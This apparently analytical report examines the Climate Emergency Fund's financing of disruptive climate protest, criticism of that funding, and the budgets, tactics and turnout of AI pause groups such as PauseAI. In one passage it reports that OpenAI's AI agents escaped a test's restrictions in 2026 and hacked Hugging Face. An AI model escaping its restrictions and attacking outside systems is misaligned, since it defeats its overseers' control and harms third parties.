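Even if one did, the rule might not apply, because it is based on campaigns to overthrow a government or drive out a foreign power. Those campaigns often won because soldiers, police or officials stopped obeying orders, which can bring down a dictator in days. Ending the use of fossil fuels takes decades of laws and investment, which have to survive changes of government and which police can't provide by refusing orders. An elected government can also ignore a huge march if most of its own voters disagree with the marchers.

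Large crowds may also partly be a sign that a campaign is about to win, rather than the reason it wins, because people are more willing to join a protest when the government already looks weak. Few campaigns in the data reached 3.5%, so it is risky to treat the number as a law. Chenoweth warned against this in 2020 and noted two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, where movements passed the threshold and still failed.

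The 3.5% rule isn't a minimum either. Most successful nonviolent campaigns involved less than 3.5% of the population, and a group that wants one policy change may need far fewer people than a group trying to remove a president.

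## What are the objections to the fund, and how do its defenders answer them?

Conservatives accuse the Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) of paying people to break the law, and some climate advocates think the protests it supports put people off. Others distrust it because an oil heiress helped found it. Most of these objections would apply to any private funder of protest, but CEF provides an unusually large share of its grantees' budgets, which makes the concern that donors steer movements more serious. Since September 2025, the US government has told investigators to examine who funds groups it links to political violence.

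### Oil money and the soup protest

On 14 October 2022, two Just Stop Oil activists threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, which was behind glass, at the National Gallery in London and then glued themselves to the wall. One of them, Phoebe Plummer, asked, "What is worth more, art or life?", The Guardian reported.

Some of the coverage soon turned to the source of the money. Fox News called Aileen Getty, whose grandfather founded Getty Oil, "a Big Oil heiress". The Art Newspaper (2022) wrote that the connection had heightened criticism of the protests, some of which targeted museums with no fossil fuel sponsors. Smithsonian Magazine's *Climate Activists Throw Soup on Vincent van Gogh's 'Sunflowers'* reported a theory that the oil industry was behind the stunt, working through Getty. CEF replied on social media that she had never worked in the industry, and asked her critics how they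 would use her money for good. Getty Oil had sold its reserves to Texaco in 1984.

Getty (2022) defended the protest the following week in a Guardian article, *I fund climate activism*. She admitted that the video shocked her at first, but she thought decades of mostly incremental activism had failed and that attacking a familiar painting had made people pay attention. She wrote that the activists never meant to do real damage and knew the painting was behind glass, whereas "our planet has no protective glass covering". She added that she didn't directly control which actions activists chose.

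Her defence had two weaknesses. She said the activists CEF supports engage in "nonviolent legal civil disobedience", but civil disobedience means breaking the law. The protest also damaged the painting's frame, for which a judge jailed Plummer for two years and the other activist, Anna Holland, for 20 months in September 2024.

The source of Getty's money does not affect whether Britain should license new oil fields. The conspiracy theory also makes little sense, since the industry would have been funding a campaign to stop its own expansion. Still, an article about a donor's grandfather takes up space that could have been used to discuss the protesters' demand.

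This objection concerns CEF and a few similar funders. One is the Equation Campaign, which supports people fighting pipelines and refineries near their homes and began with a $30 million pledge from two Rockefeller heirs. The problem has shrunk at CEF because Getty has left the board and other donors have given more.

### Paying for other people's arrests

Caitlin Sutherland of the conservative watchdog Americans for Public Trust called CEF "the ATM that radical environmental activists turn to" in the Washington Examiner's *Hollywood and left-wing foundations behind climate charity quietly bankrolling extremist protest groups* (2023). She wanted more scrutiny of its donors and its ties to mainstream environmental groups. Power The Future, a campaign group that supports the energy industry, described the museum protests as "eco-terrorism" funded by celebrities and the super-rich.

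Throwing soup at a pane of glass is hard to describe as "terrorism". Fox News reported a more serious harm: Just Stop Oil's road blockades had forced some emergency vehicles to take different routes.

The conservative press has found real information about CEF's donors. The Examiner reported that the Marin Community Foundation, a California charity that holds donor-advised funds, gave CEF $350,000 in 2020. That was about a quarter of CEF's revenue that year, and the public can't tell which of the foundation's donors recommended the gift. The reporting on who received CEF's money is less reliable. The Examiner grouped Declare Emergency, which had smeared paint on a sculpture's case in Washington, with organisations that CEF funds directly or through a coalition. A member of Declare Emergency told the paper that the group belonged to the A22 Network but got no money from it.

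Critics object to foreign money in both directions. Catenacci attacked CEF for sending American money to protesters in Europe. *New Report Exposes the Foreign Cash Behind 'Extremist Climate Activist Movement'* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that Sutherland's organisation counts more than $130 million in foreign donations to US climate groups. O'Neil points out that US law bars foreigners from donating to candidates but lets them give to tax-exempt groups. CEF's donors benefit from a similar gap abroad. A Californian can't normally give a large sum to a British political party, but can help pay an organiser who puts pressure on that party. Voters could reasonably object to this even if they agree with the cause.

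CEF's main answer is that it pays only for lawful work and requires grantees to spend its money only on lawful work. The founders' lawyers included Marcus Owens, a former head of the IRS division that oversees tax-exempt organisations, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. A Just Stop Oil spokesperson gave the Examiner a moral defence instead, calling nonviolent civil disobedience "the tool of last resort in a democracy" and citing the suffragettes and the US civil rights movement.

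The legal answer doesn't address the objection that activists take risks that donors don't. In its 2026 brochure, the Climate Emergency Fund tells donors that they are "fully insulated from legal risk", while some of the people its grants help to recruit go to prison. The fund's rules prevent it from paying their bail. But the civil rights movement relied on rich supporters too. The singer Harry Belafonte raised bail money for demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, and few people now think he was wrong. If he was right, any objection to wealthy people supporting civil disobedience has to depend on the cause, the tactics or the donor's nationality.

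### Are paid activists a real movement?

Miranda Whelehan of Just Stop Oil told Buckley that the group's members were overworked until CEF gave them close to $1 million (*These Groups Want Disruptive Climate Protests. Oil Heirs Are Funding Them*, New York Times, August 2022). The money helped cover salaries for 40 organisers and activists. If CEF's grants had paid those salaries in full and nothing else, the average salary would have been about $25,000.

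People who take a salary for protesting might seem less sincere than volunteers. Salamon replied that the recipients had already been working around the clock without pay, often until their savings ran out. Katie Redford, director of the Equation Campaign, said it was unfair to expect Indigenous, Black, brown and poor people on the front lines to keep working for free. Her point applies more to people living beside a refinery than to most of Just Stop Oil's members.

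The pay is modest in any case. CEF says its grantees often pay staff only enough to live on. Climate Defiance offered more, advertising for an organising director at up to $72,000 a year, according to the Examiner. Most protesters get nothing. In April 2022, about 1,000 scientists in 25 countries joined Scientist Rebellion's protests without pay. CEF gave the group $100,000, or about $100 per participant, for organisers' and consultants' wages, travel and rented space.

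Activists also seem unlikely to do this for the money. Louis McKechnie, who tied himself to a goalpost during a Premier League football match for Just Stop Oil, told Buckley that he had been arrested about 20 times and expelled from his university. He had received so many death threats that he deleted his social media accounts.

A better version of the objection is that paid organisers can make a small group look like a large one. A politician who sees a protest every week may assume that thousands of people are involved, when the same few hundred keep protesting. CEF says it covers 50% to 95% of many grantees' annual operating costs, so their level of activity may depend more on the fund's budget than on public support. One test is whether a group can later fund itself. CEF says the A22 Network now does, though many grantees never manage to.

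Trade unions and churches also pay people to organise volunteers, so the objection applies to paid organising in general, including at groups funded entirely by their own members.

### Do donors steer the groups they fund?

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that private funders can use a group's need for money to change what it works on. She called this "movement capture", and her main example was the NAACP, a leading US civil rights organisation.

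In the early 1920s the NAACP concentrated on fighting lynching and mob violence. It needed money, and the Garland Fund, which a young heir had created in 1922, was one of the few possible sources. The Garland Fund's directors were more interested in labour and education. Francis argues that their influence helped push the NAACP away from its work against racial violence and towards a legal campaign against segregated schools.

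Whether this was capture can be disputed. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP, also sat on the Garland Fund's board, and the school campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. Francis is concerned with what the NAACP gave up to pursue that campaign. Her argument also implies that donors can change a movement's priorities without running any of its campaigns.

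After the soup protest, CEF wrote of its grantees, "We don't tell them what to do." But it had already announced that October 2022 would be a month of "sustained, disruptive protest" in 11 countries, and the Guardian reported that the funders promised similar stunts in the following weeks. CEF therefore knew the general plan and was publicising it, even if it had no say in the choice of painting.

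CEF's funding criteria probably matter more than any instructions. It funds only disruptive groups and their helpers, and it grades grantees on recruitment, attendance, press coverage and progress towards policy victories. The share of grantees earning a B- or better rose from 40% in 2021 to 80% in 2022 and 2023. Median press mentions per $1,000 granted rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 2.7 in 2022. CEF treats these results as evidence that it chose better groups, but organisers can also infer from them what kind of protest is likely to please their group's main donor.

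This pressure pushes groups towards confrontation, whereas the Garland Fund favoured court cases. A CEF grantee that switched from blockades to door-knocking could lose most of its income. The disruption-only rule leaves some room for other tactics, since CEF has backed Assemble UK and its citizens' assemblies. CEF also didn't turn Just Stop Oil into a disruptive group, since the group's co-founder Roger Hallam was committed to civil disobedience before CEF existed.

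The claim that CEF is hands-off is harder to defend for the Climate Resistance Incubator, which chose its issues before it looked for teams, and for CEF's start-up grants to campaigns against data centres. Although a new group can still refuse the money or the advice, CEF has helped choose the issue before the group has its own agenda. This may produce better campaigns, since the coaches have decades of experience, but it also makes CEF partly responsible for the strategy.

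Any private funder can steer a movement, but the risk is greater with CEF because it is often a group's largest donor and now helps design some campaigns.

### Tactics that repel the public

Some people who want faster action on climate change think CEF's grantees choose the wrong targets. Dale Vince stopped funding Just Stop Oil because he thought more protests would be counterproductive, and Getty herself came to disagree with CEF's exclusive focus on disruption. They worry that commuters and museum visitors, who don't issue oil licences, may blame the climate movement for the inconvenience.

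Patrick Moore, an early leader of Greenpeace, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that defacing the Mona Lisa was "sacrilege". But he left Greenpeace in the 1980s and says there is no evidence that the Earth faces doom, so he rejects the cause as well as the tactics and does not belong in this group.

Salamon told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that she found the question of why Just Stop Oil had thrown soup at a painting "very frustrating". The group had already blockaded oil terminals that spring, but the soup got far more attention. Her answer explains why the activists moved to museums, but it doesn't show that the attention helped.

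Others say they are "not trying to be popular," as Zain Haq put it. Haq co-founded Save Old Growth, a Canadian group that blocked roads to stop logging and received $170,000 from CEF. CEF's defenders often cite Martin Luther King's 63% disapproval rating in the years before his death. His example shows that a great movement leader can be unpopular, but his biggest legislative victories, the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, came before that rating, which dates from 1966. Gallup's earlier polls had found Americans about evenly divided over him.

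A protest that annoys most people can still make sense for a group that needs recruits. McKechnie said his football protest would be a "massive win" if even 1% of the crowd looked up Just Stop Oil. In a crowd of 40,000, that would be 400 people, about as many as the group said police had arrested in its first month. At a later meeting, a new member said he had come after seeing someone "lock himself to the pitch" at a match. But this reasoning doesn't work for a group that needs the support of a majority of voters.

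The research so far suggests that disruptive protest makes the protesters unpopular, as these critics say, but mostly doesn't reduce support for climate policy, with Germany a possible exception. The critics object to disruptive protest itself, and their objection would be just as strong if volunteers paid for everything. But it matters a lot to CEF because the fund supports only disruptive campaigns.

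### Official pressure on protest funders

In April 2025 The Daily Climate's *Trump signals crackdown on environmental nonprofits by targeting their tax-exempt status* described reports that President Trump was preparing orders against environmental charities. Bonasia (2025) reported in *Trump Blinks in Earth Day Assault on U.S. Climate Non-Profits* that the White House denied this within days.

Five months later, on 25 September, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and "organized political violence". It covers groups and their institutional and individual funders, according to the Benicia Independent's *What Is NSPM-7?*, and more than 3,000 nonprofits warned about it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expected prosecutors to prioritise offences connected to such violence, including trespassing and property damage. Another firm, DLA Piper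 (2025), expected the Treasury to map donor networks.

GCN, which advises nonprofits, said the memorandum creates no new legal powers but warned that the memorandum's emphasis on "indirect" support could bring scrutiny to many groups engaged in legitimate advocacy. CEF's grantees trespass, and CEF pays to train people for their campaigns. Since CEF supports only nonviolent groups, its exposure depends largely on whether officials treat a sit-in or paint on a wall as political violence.

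Tax law may be a more direct threat. In August 2026 the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were drafting a plan to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning nonprofits. It named the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Two Democratic senators demanded to see the plan in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), noting that federal law bars senior officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Two House Democrats introduced a bill that would require evidence and a fair process before the IRS revokes a group's status, according to Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'*.

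The Republican-led House Ways and Means Committee has referred 11 nonprofits to the Treasury over allegations that include terrorism ties and foreign influence, which the groups deny, according to Fox News' *Tax committee Republicans press for Treasury crackdown on nonprofits*. In September 2026 another House committee began investigating 19 environmental groups over their lawsuits rather than their protests, according to the petition site Civic Shout's *House Republicans*.

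State officials have focused on foreign donors. In a February 2026 letter published by the Nebraska Attorney General (2026), state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate 37 more organisations that had received money from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation. The foundation's co-founder, Sir Christopher Hohn, donated to Extinction Rebellion in 2019.

The inquiry closest to CEF's current plans concerns data centres. On 22 September 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote to the Treasury and the IRS, asking them to investigate whether tax-exempt groups with ties to China had helped fund opposition to data centres, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). One of the chairmen, Jason Smith, said the network was "not an organic grassroots movement". The letter focused on groups linked to Neville Roy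 Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai. CEF has no known connection to him, but it is now funding campaigns on the same issue.

None of these officials appears to have named CEF in public, and CEF doesn't appear to have responded publicly to their actions. CEF could still be under investigation, because IRS audits are confidential. Its brochure condemns "assaults on civil liberties" in general and offers donors anonymity, which more of them chose in 2025. CEF's promise that donors are "fully insulated" from legal risk is too strong. A lawful gift is unlikely to get a donor prosecuted, but investigators could still ask about it, and later gifts would no longer be tax-deductible if CEF lost its tax-exempt status.

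The pressure can affect donations even if officials never act. *Big Green NGOs Suddenly Backing Off Climate Spending*, a post by the blogger energysecurityfreedom, quotes a Bloomberg report that some climate donors are avoiding work on phasing out fossil fuels. "The bark has been bigger than the bite thus far," Randall Kempner of the Climate Philanthropy Catalyst Coalition told Bloomberg, "but there's fear out there." CEF ended 2025 with only enough cash and investments to cover about two months' spending. If its largest donors held back donations until an investigation ended, CEF could have to cut grants even if the investigation found nothing.

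## How large is AI pause activism, and who pays for it?

AI pause activism is still small. Its biggest protests in 2026 drew between 300 and about 1,000 people. PauseAI, the movement's main international group, says it has run on less than $600,000 since 2023. The Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) granted nearly seven times as much in 2025 alone. Some newer groups may have more money than PauseAI, but they don't name their donors.

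### The groups and their tactics

PauseAI wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, describes PauseAI as a federation of more than 15 national groups that run their own campaigns under a shared mission and code of conduct. Volunteers email politicians, ask to meet them and hold marches to show how many voters care. PauseAI believes some politicians already accept the case for a pause but won't act without public pressure. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

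*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that PauseAI doesn't allow civil disobedience, which helps explain why a separate group, Stop AI, exists. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, and Reichstadter later helped found Stop AI in San Francisco. He had learned his tactics in protests over other issues. In 2022 he went on hunger strike over climate change in Miami, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike for 30 days outside the AI company Anthropic. Several news outlets covered the strike, but Anthropic didn't respond.

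A hunger strike is legal, but earlier protests outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters led to arrests and criminal charges, according to *San Francisco*, an article on the German site rf-news. The article doesn't identify the protesters.

PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI and has its own leaders. One of its staff, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's article, said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Its director, Holly Elmore, also tells people who work for AI companies that their work is morally wrong. Some readers of the article liked this, but one critic called it a series of personal attacks and said he would give money to neither organisation while they shared a name. PauseAI can therefore lose donors because of the conduct of a group it doesn't control.

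PauseAI UK belongs to the federation and combines marches with lobbying. More than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments.

London also has a more disruptive group, Pull the Plug, which launched in January 2026 and has about 300 members. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes how three members entered a hotel dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Two unfurled a banner and shouted while the third filmed, and they posted the clip on Instagram. Climate Defiance, which CEF funds, uses much the same method against US politicians. Pull the Plug advocates direct action, which can be disruptive without being illegal. The group itself demands more democratic control and regulation of AI, but it has marched with PauseAI UK for a pause.

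Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, organises marches in San Francisco. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reported that the group asks the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. A chief executive could accept this without falling behind competitors. Police closed streets for the group's July march, and the protesters had no confrontations with them.

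The newest group is Irreplaceable, which organised the "Freeze AI Now" walkouts, a disruptive but usually legal tactic, on 20 October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group, which launched in August. Its partners, listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, include National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, which is CEF's model for new campaigns.

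### Budgets, staff and donors

| Group | Civil disobedience | Money | Paid staff | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Forbids it | Under $600,000 since 2023 | Executive team and several country organisers | Future of Life Institute, individuals |
| PauseAI UK | Forbids it, as part of PauseAI | About £100,000 a year | A director and a deputy | PauseAI until mid-2026, individuals |
| PauseAI US | Not among its stated tactics | – | Three | Individuals, early grants linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
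| Stop AI | Favours it | – | – | – |
| Stop the AI Race | Not among its stated tactics | – | – | – |
| Pull the Plug | Advocates direct action | – | – | An anonymous AI industry worker |
| Irreplaceable | Uses walkouts | – | Organisers at $2,000 a week | Undisclosed |

Da Rui and Fournes's total for PauseAI is the budget it had operated on, while the group's own funding page counts donations, reportedly about €715,000. At $1.10 to the euro, that is almost $790,000, or $190,000 more than their total. When they wrote, PauseAI had enough money left for about four months, which would cost $100,000 at the $300,000 a year that PauseAI considers the minimum for survival. The other $90,000 could be later gifts, unpaid pledges or the effect of exchange rates. PauseAI says on its website that its Dutch foundation has promised accounts for February 2024 to December 2025 within six months of the end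 of that period. Those would be a better guide than either total.

The funding page also reportedly shows that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave €422,961 in 2025. That is 59% of all the donations listed. CEF's largest contributor provided 41% of its donations in 2023, so PauseAI seems to depend more heavily on one donor than CEF did. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI is never again "one grant away from closing".

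Most people who work for PauseAI are unpaid. An undated PauseAI roadmap lists about €90,000 in the bank and more than €40,000 in small grants to volunteers' projects. In a December appeal, PauseAI sought €21,000 for stipends for at least ten volunteers in 2026. Even if other donors had doubled that amount, each volunteer would have received no more than €4,200 on average for the year, which would help with expenses but not replace a salary. Fournes worked full-time without pay for two years, mostly building the French group.

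That group may be the best sign that PauseAI can raise money without a large donor. It has more than 100 paying members and pays its own staff, and da Rui and Fournes call it their first self-sustaining chapter. But they don't report its income, and 100 ordinary subscriptions would rarely cover one full salary, so it presumably also receives larger gifts.

PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026, and it isn't clear whether a donor gave it enough to last longer. It was still organising protests in September, and PauseAI UK held a march in late November. But the British group now raises its own money, so its survival doesn't show that the international organisation found more funding.

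PauseAI UK was also short of money. PauseAI paid all of PauseAI UK's costs until the end of June 2026, then expected it to support itself. In an appeal for donations, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for about three months of minimal spending and had raised around £13,000 in two months. At that rate it would raise £78,000 a year, not far short of the £100,000 it needs. But its director is also studying for a PhD at Oxford, and a group with two leaders and little cash can't easily run a campaign every month.

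PauseAI US had a similar funding scare in 2024. Elmore (2024) explained in *AMA PauseAI US needs money* that the group had received nothing in the main funding round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. It had previously received several smaller grants through the same fund. PauseAI US gained 501(c)(3) status that December, but it still had only three employees in mid-2026.

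Pull the Plug's organisers told a reporter that their anonymous backer works in the AI industry, and tech insiders fund several other campaigns against rapid AI development. Some of these donors may know the risks better than anyone. Their gifts also make the campaigns easy to criticise, as Aileen Getty's oil fortune did for CEF, and keeping a donor's name secret makes it harder for a campaign to answer suspicions about the donor's motives.

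Irreplaceable may be the richest of these groups. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile Protos article, reports that the group advertised for organisers at $2,000 a week, each to coordinate about a dozen flagship campuses, and that it was planning walkouts at more than 100 colleges. At that rate, covering 100 colleges would take eight or nine organisers and cost about $17,000 a week, more than four times PauseAI's average weekly spending since 2023. The true figure could be much lower, because Irreplaceable may have hired fewer people and left some campuses to volunteers.

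Irreplaceable's donors are unknown. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated there. Donors who worry about AI risk may therefore have paid for the launch, although neither fact proves it. Protos quotes a sceptic who called the campaign "astroturfing", meaning a paid campaign that pretends to be spontaneous. Irreplaceable could answer the charge more easily if it named its donors.

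### How many people turn up?

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, recalled that he and the organiser were the only two people at the first London protest (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's recollection published by Extinction Rebellion UK, puts it in the "thousands". PauseAI's figure is more believable, since organisers have little reason to undercount their own march.

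The counts for the San Francisco march on 11 July are closer together. Financial Express reported about 400 people and rf-news about 350, while the writer Robin Sloan, who was there, put attendance in the "low hundreds" (Sloan, in *Stop AI march*). Trazzi counted nearly 200 at his previous march, in March, so attendance may have doubled in under four months.

Accounts of the London march on 21 November differ more. PauseAI UK organised the march, which went from near the BBC to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* both reported "hundreds" of people. The Russian site Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»* reported about 1,000, citing a correspondent for the news agency TASS. The Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir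 una pausa a la IA* gives almost the same number, but it probably isn't a separate count, because it quotes the same protester in nearly the same words. A crowd of 800 or 900 would fit every report.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | 350 to 400 | rf-news, Financial Express |
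| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 | Anews, Подмосковье сегодня |

The October figure is hard to compare with the others because it covers a single Tuesday rally outside OpenAI's office, and activists held rallies in 50 US cities and on college campuses that day. If every city had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been 1,200, more than at any of the marches. Some cities may have drawn far more, and others almost none. Irreplaceable spread its protest across the country within two months of its launch, which takes organising capacity, but there is no sign that it drew a large crowd in San Francisco.

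Even the November march was small by the standards of the climate movement. In April 2019, police arrested more people at Extinction Rebellion's London protests than, by most estimates, attended the march.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 at the February march to about 730 at the November march, almost nine months later.

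That is within the range of the reports, but the range is too wide to test the claim well. If 1,000 people came, attendance doubled in about five months, but if "hundreds" meant 400, it was doubling only about every 22 months.

The right starting point for measuring growth is also unclear. PauseAI UK said that its supporters and Pull the Plug's attended the February march in equal numbers, which would make about 150 each. If only PauseAI UK's supporters came in November, even a crowd of 400 would mean a doubling time of a little over six months. But some of Pull the Plug's supporters probably came too, and nobody has reported how many.

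*One year of PauseAI UK* describes the growth as only very roughly exponential. A reader of the post calculated that, if it continued, the February crowd would become 600 by October 2026. The group's few dedicated volunteers would become the 10,000 it hopes for in about six years, and the march of one million people it also imagines would be nearly seven years away. PauseAI UK doesn't expect to get there by steady growth alone. It imagines an AI disaster that alarms millions of people, followed by a protest that its volunteers are ready to organise.

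Two milder events happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test's restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face attack, according to Formosa Deportiva, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Foot reported that "tens of thousands" of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, a figure that probably includes people who only signed a petition or joined a mailing list.

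The news therefore explains at least part of the growth between February and November. Miller said as much in September, when he told Foot that growth had been steady until a sudden change "last week". PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so it was ready to use the attention. There is no good way to separate the effect of the news from the effect of PauseAI's organising without a comparable country where people read the same news but had no PauseAI group.

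Sign-ups rose more than march attendance did. In the week of Coxon's warning, about 14 times as many people volunteered as in a normal week before the hack. The November crowd was at most a little over three times the size of February's. The comparison is rough, because the sign-ups came from many countries and the march was in one city. Some volunteers may also have preferred to write to politicians. Still, a surge of alarm seems to increase sign-ups more easily than attendance at a march two months later.

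### What polls say about a pause

Far more people agree with limits on AI than campaign for them. In a British poll by YouGov and Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, 60% of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023).

This poll is three years old, so it doesn't measure how people reacted to the incidents of 2026. It also asked about a ban on AI smarter than humans, which some people might support while opposing a pause on today's most advanced systems. And respondents could agree without weighing a ban against cheaper services or the risk that another country would ignore it.

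If 60% of British adults still held that view, they would number about 33 million, and a march of 1,000 would be one in every 33,000 of them. The rest could still have been sincere, since most people who support a policy never march for it, and many wouldn't have known about this march.

Some actions take much less effort. PauseAI uses an online tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Twelve national groups used it or similar methods in a campaign around an AI summit in India, and their supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. That is several times the number who marched in London in February, but a tiny share of the people who tell pollsters they are worried.

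An Australian volunteer found the same gap at his first meeting with a politician's aide. He knew of surveys in which about four-fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects, yet the aide told him that no constituent had ever raised the subject. He found this implausible at the time but later concluded that people can be concerned without contacting a politician. PauseAI's Australian group now shares sample emails and sends experienced volunteers to other people's first meetings. This help could lead more concerned people to act, although the group is still working out how to measure its results.

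The people who do act don't all want the same thing. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* found a similar mix at the February march, where Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." In San Francisco in October, one protester's sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Someone who marches for that reason adds to the turnout for a pause, but might stop protesting if data centres used less water.

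## Would a similar fund make AI pause activism much larger?

A fund the size of the Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) could pay for about 60 AI pause organisers, who would make the movement much more active but might not make its protests much larger. For turnout to grow fivefold, each organiser would have to bring between 40 and 95 people who wouldn't otherwise have come. PauseAI UK may have managed that in London, but alarming news about AI helped it, and London has unusually many people who already worry about AI.

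### Does a fund for AI protest already exist?

Nobody appears to run a fund for AI protest on CEF's scale, though there are smaller schemes. PauseAI has given volunteers grants that total about half of one average CEF grant. It has also asked donors to fund volunteer stipends of €175 a month, which it claims is enough to turn someone who helps for a few hours at weekends into a chapter leader.

In 2025 a separate grants programme invited applications from people who could organise frequent protests for a pause or make popular videos about AI risk. It was meant for applicants who already had an audience and worked fast, so it was a poor fit for new groups that needed seed funding. A proposal that year asked individual donors to support many groups at once, including voice actors, tech workers, churches and Stop AI, and to pay coaches to train them. This resembles CEF's approach, but the proposal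 didn't create a pooled fund.

The British charity CEEALAR has also offered to support people working towards a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Its invitation, *Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work*, ruled out party politics and needless provocation, and said protesters should follow a code of conduct.

The large funders of AI safety work don't appear to have published a position on protest, so their grants are the best guide to what they think. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest known donor, but its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* grants are for gentler kinds of campaigning, such as educational materials for religious communities and work to raise public awareness of superhuman AI. By late 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given PauseAI US only small grants. PauseAI UK suggests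 that some donors are cautious partly because they also support think tanks that don't want to be associated with grassroots campaigns.

These funders could afford much more. According to a PauseAI reply under da Rui and Fournes's article, the Future of Life Institute spent a total of $17 million in 2024, about four times what CEF granted in 2025.

One donor first gave to PauseAI and PauseAI US on a guess that protests work, then reviewed the strongest studies and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help (*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, 2025). That conclusion supports funding marches more than it supports funding disruptive protests, as CEF does.

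### The case for a fund

PauseAI says it has more willing people than it can use. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer even before the surge of September 2026. Da Rui and Fournes report that newcomers arrive faster than the international organisation can take them in, although some national groups can keep up. Somebody has to reply to these people, invite them to a meeting and give them something to do. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans each new local group's first event, travels to the city and helps with flyers and online publicity. Donors could pay several people to do this for less than one policy think tank costs.

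In support of this approach, Da Rui and Fournes cite a 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. The strength of their convictions made less difference. If AI protest works the same way, most people who worry about AI will stay at home until they know someone who is going. Unlike adverts, paid organisers can build groups in which people get to know each other.

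PauseAI also argues that donors must give money before a crisis, because afterwards it will be too late to recruit and train people. It borrows Mark and Paul Engler's idea of a "moment of the whirlwind", a brief surge in which far more people than usual want to join a movement. Paul Engler helps lead CEF's Climate Resistance Incubator, so the fund already bases some of its grants on this theory.

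In September 2026, sign-ups to PauseAI grew much more than attendance at the next London march did. A better-staffed group might have persuaded more of the new volunteers to march, though it's also possible that most of them never wanted to do more than sign up.

PauseAI's leaders are confident that more money would help them build a larger movement. Fournes sees a more than 80% chance that ten times the resources would build a large, effective movement within two years. In the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller gives his group a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world if its funding and staff stay the same, and about a 50% chance if it had ten staff. He counts anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests, as a dedicated volunteer. Both men are asking for money, and neither bases his estimates on a test.

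Miller has some evidence that organising matters. The group's February 2025 protest was unusually small, and he says this was because he was busy and put far less work into it. Attendance at the other protests also rose and fell with the effort spent on them. But organisers probably work hardest on the events they already expect to be big, so we can't infer from this how many people an extra organiser would bring.

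### Where the comparison with climate protest breaks down

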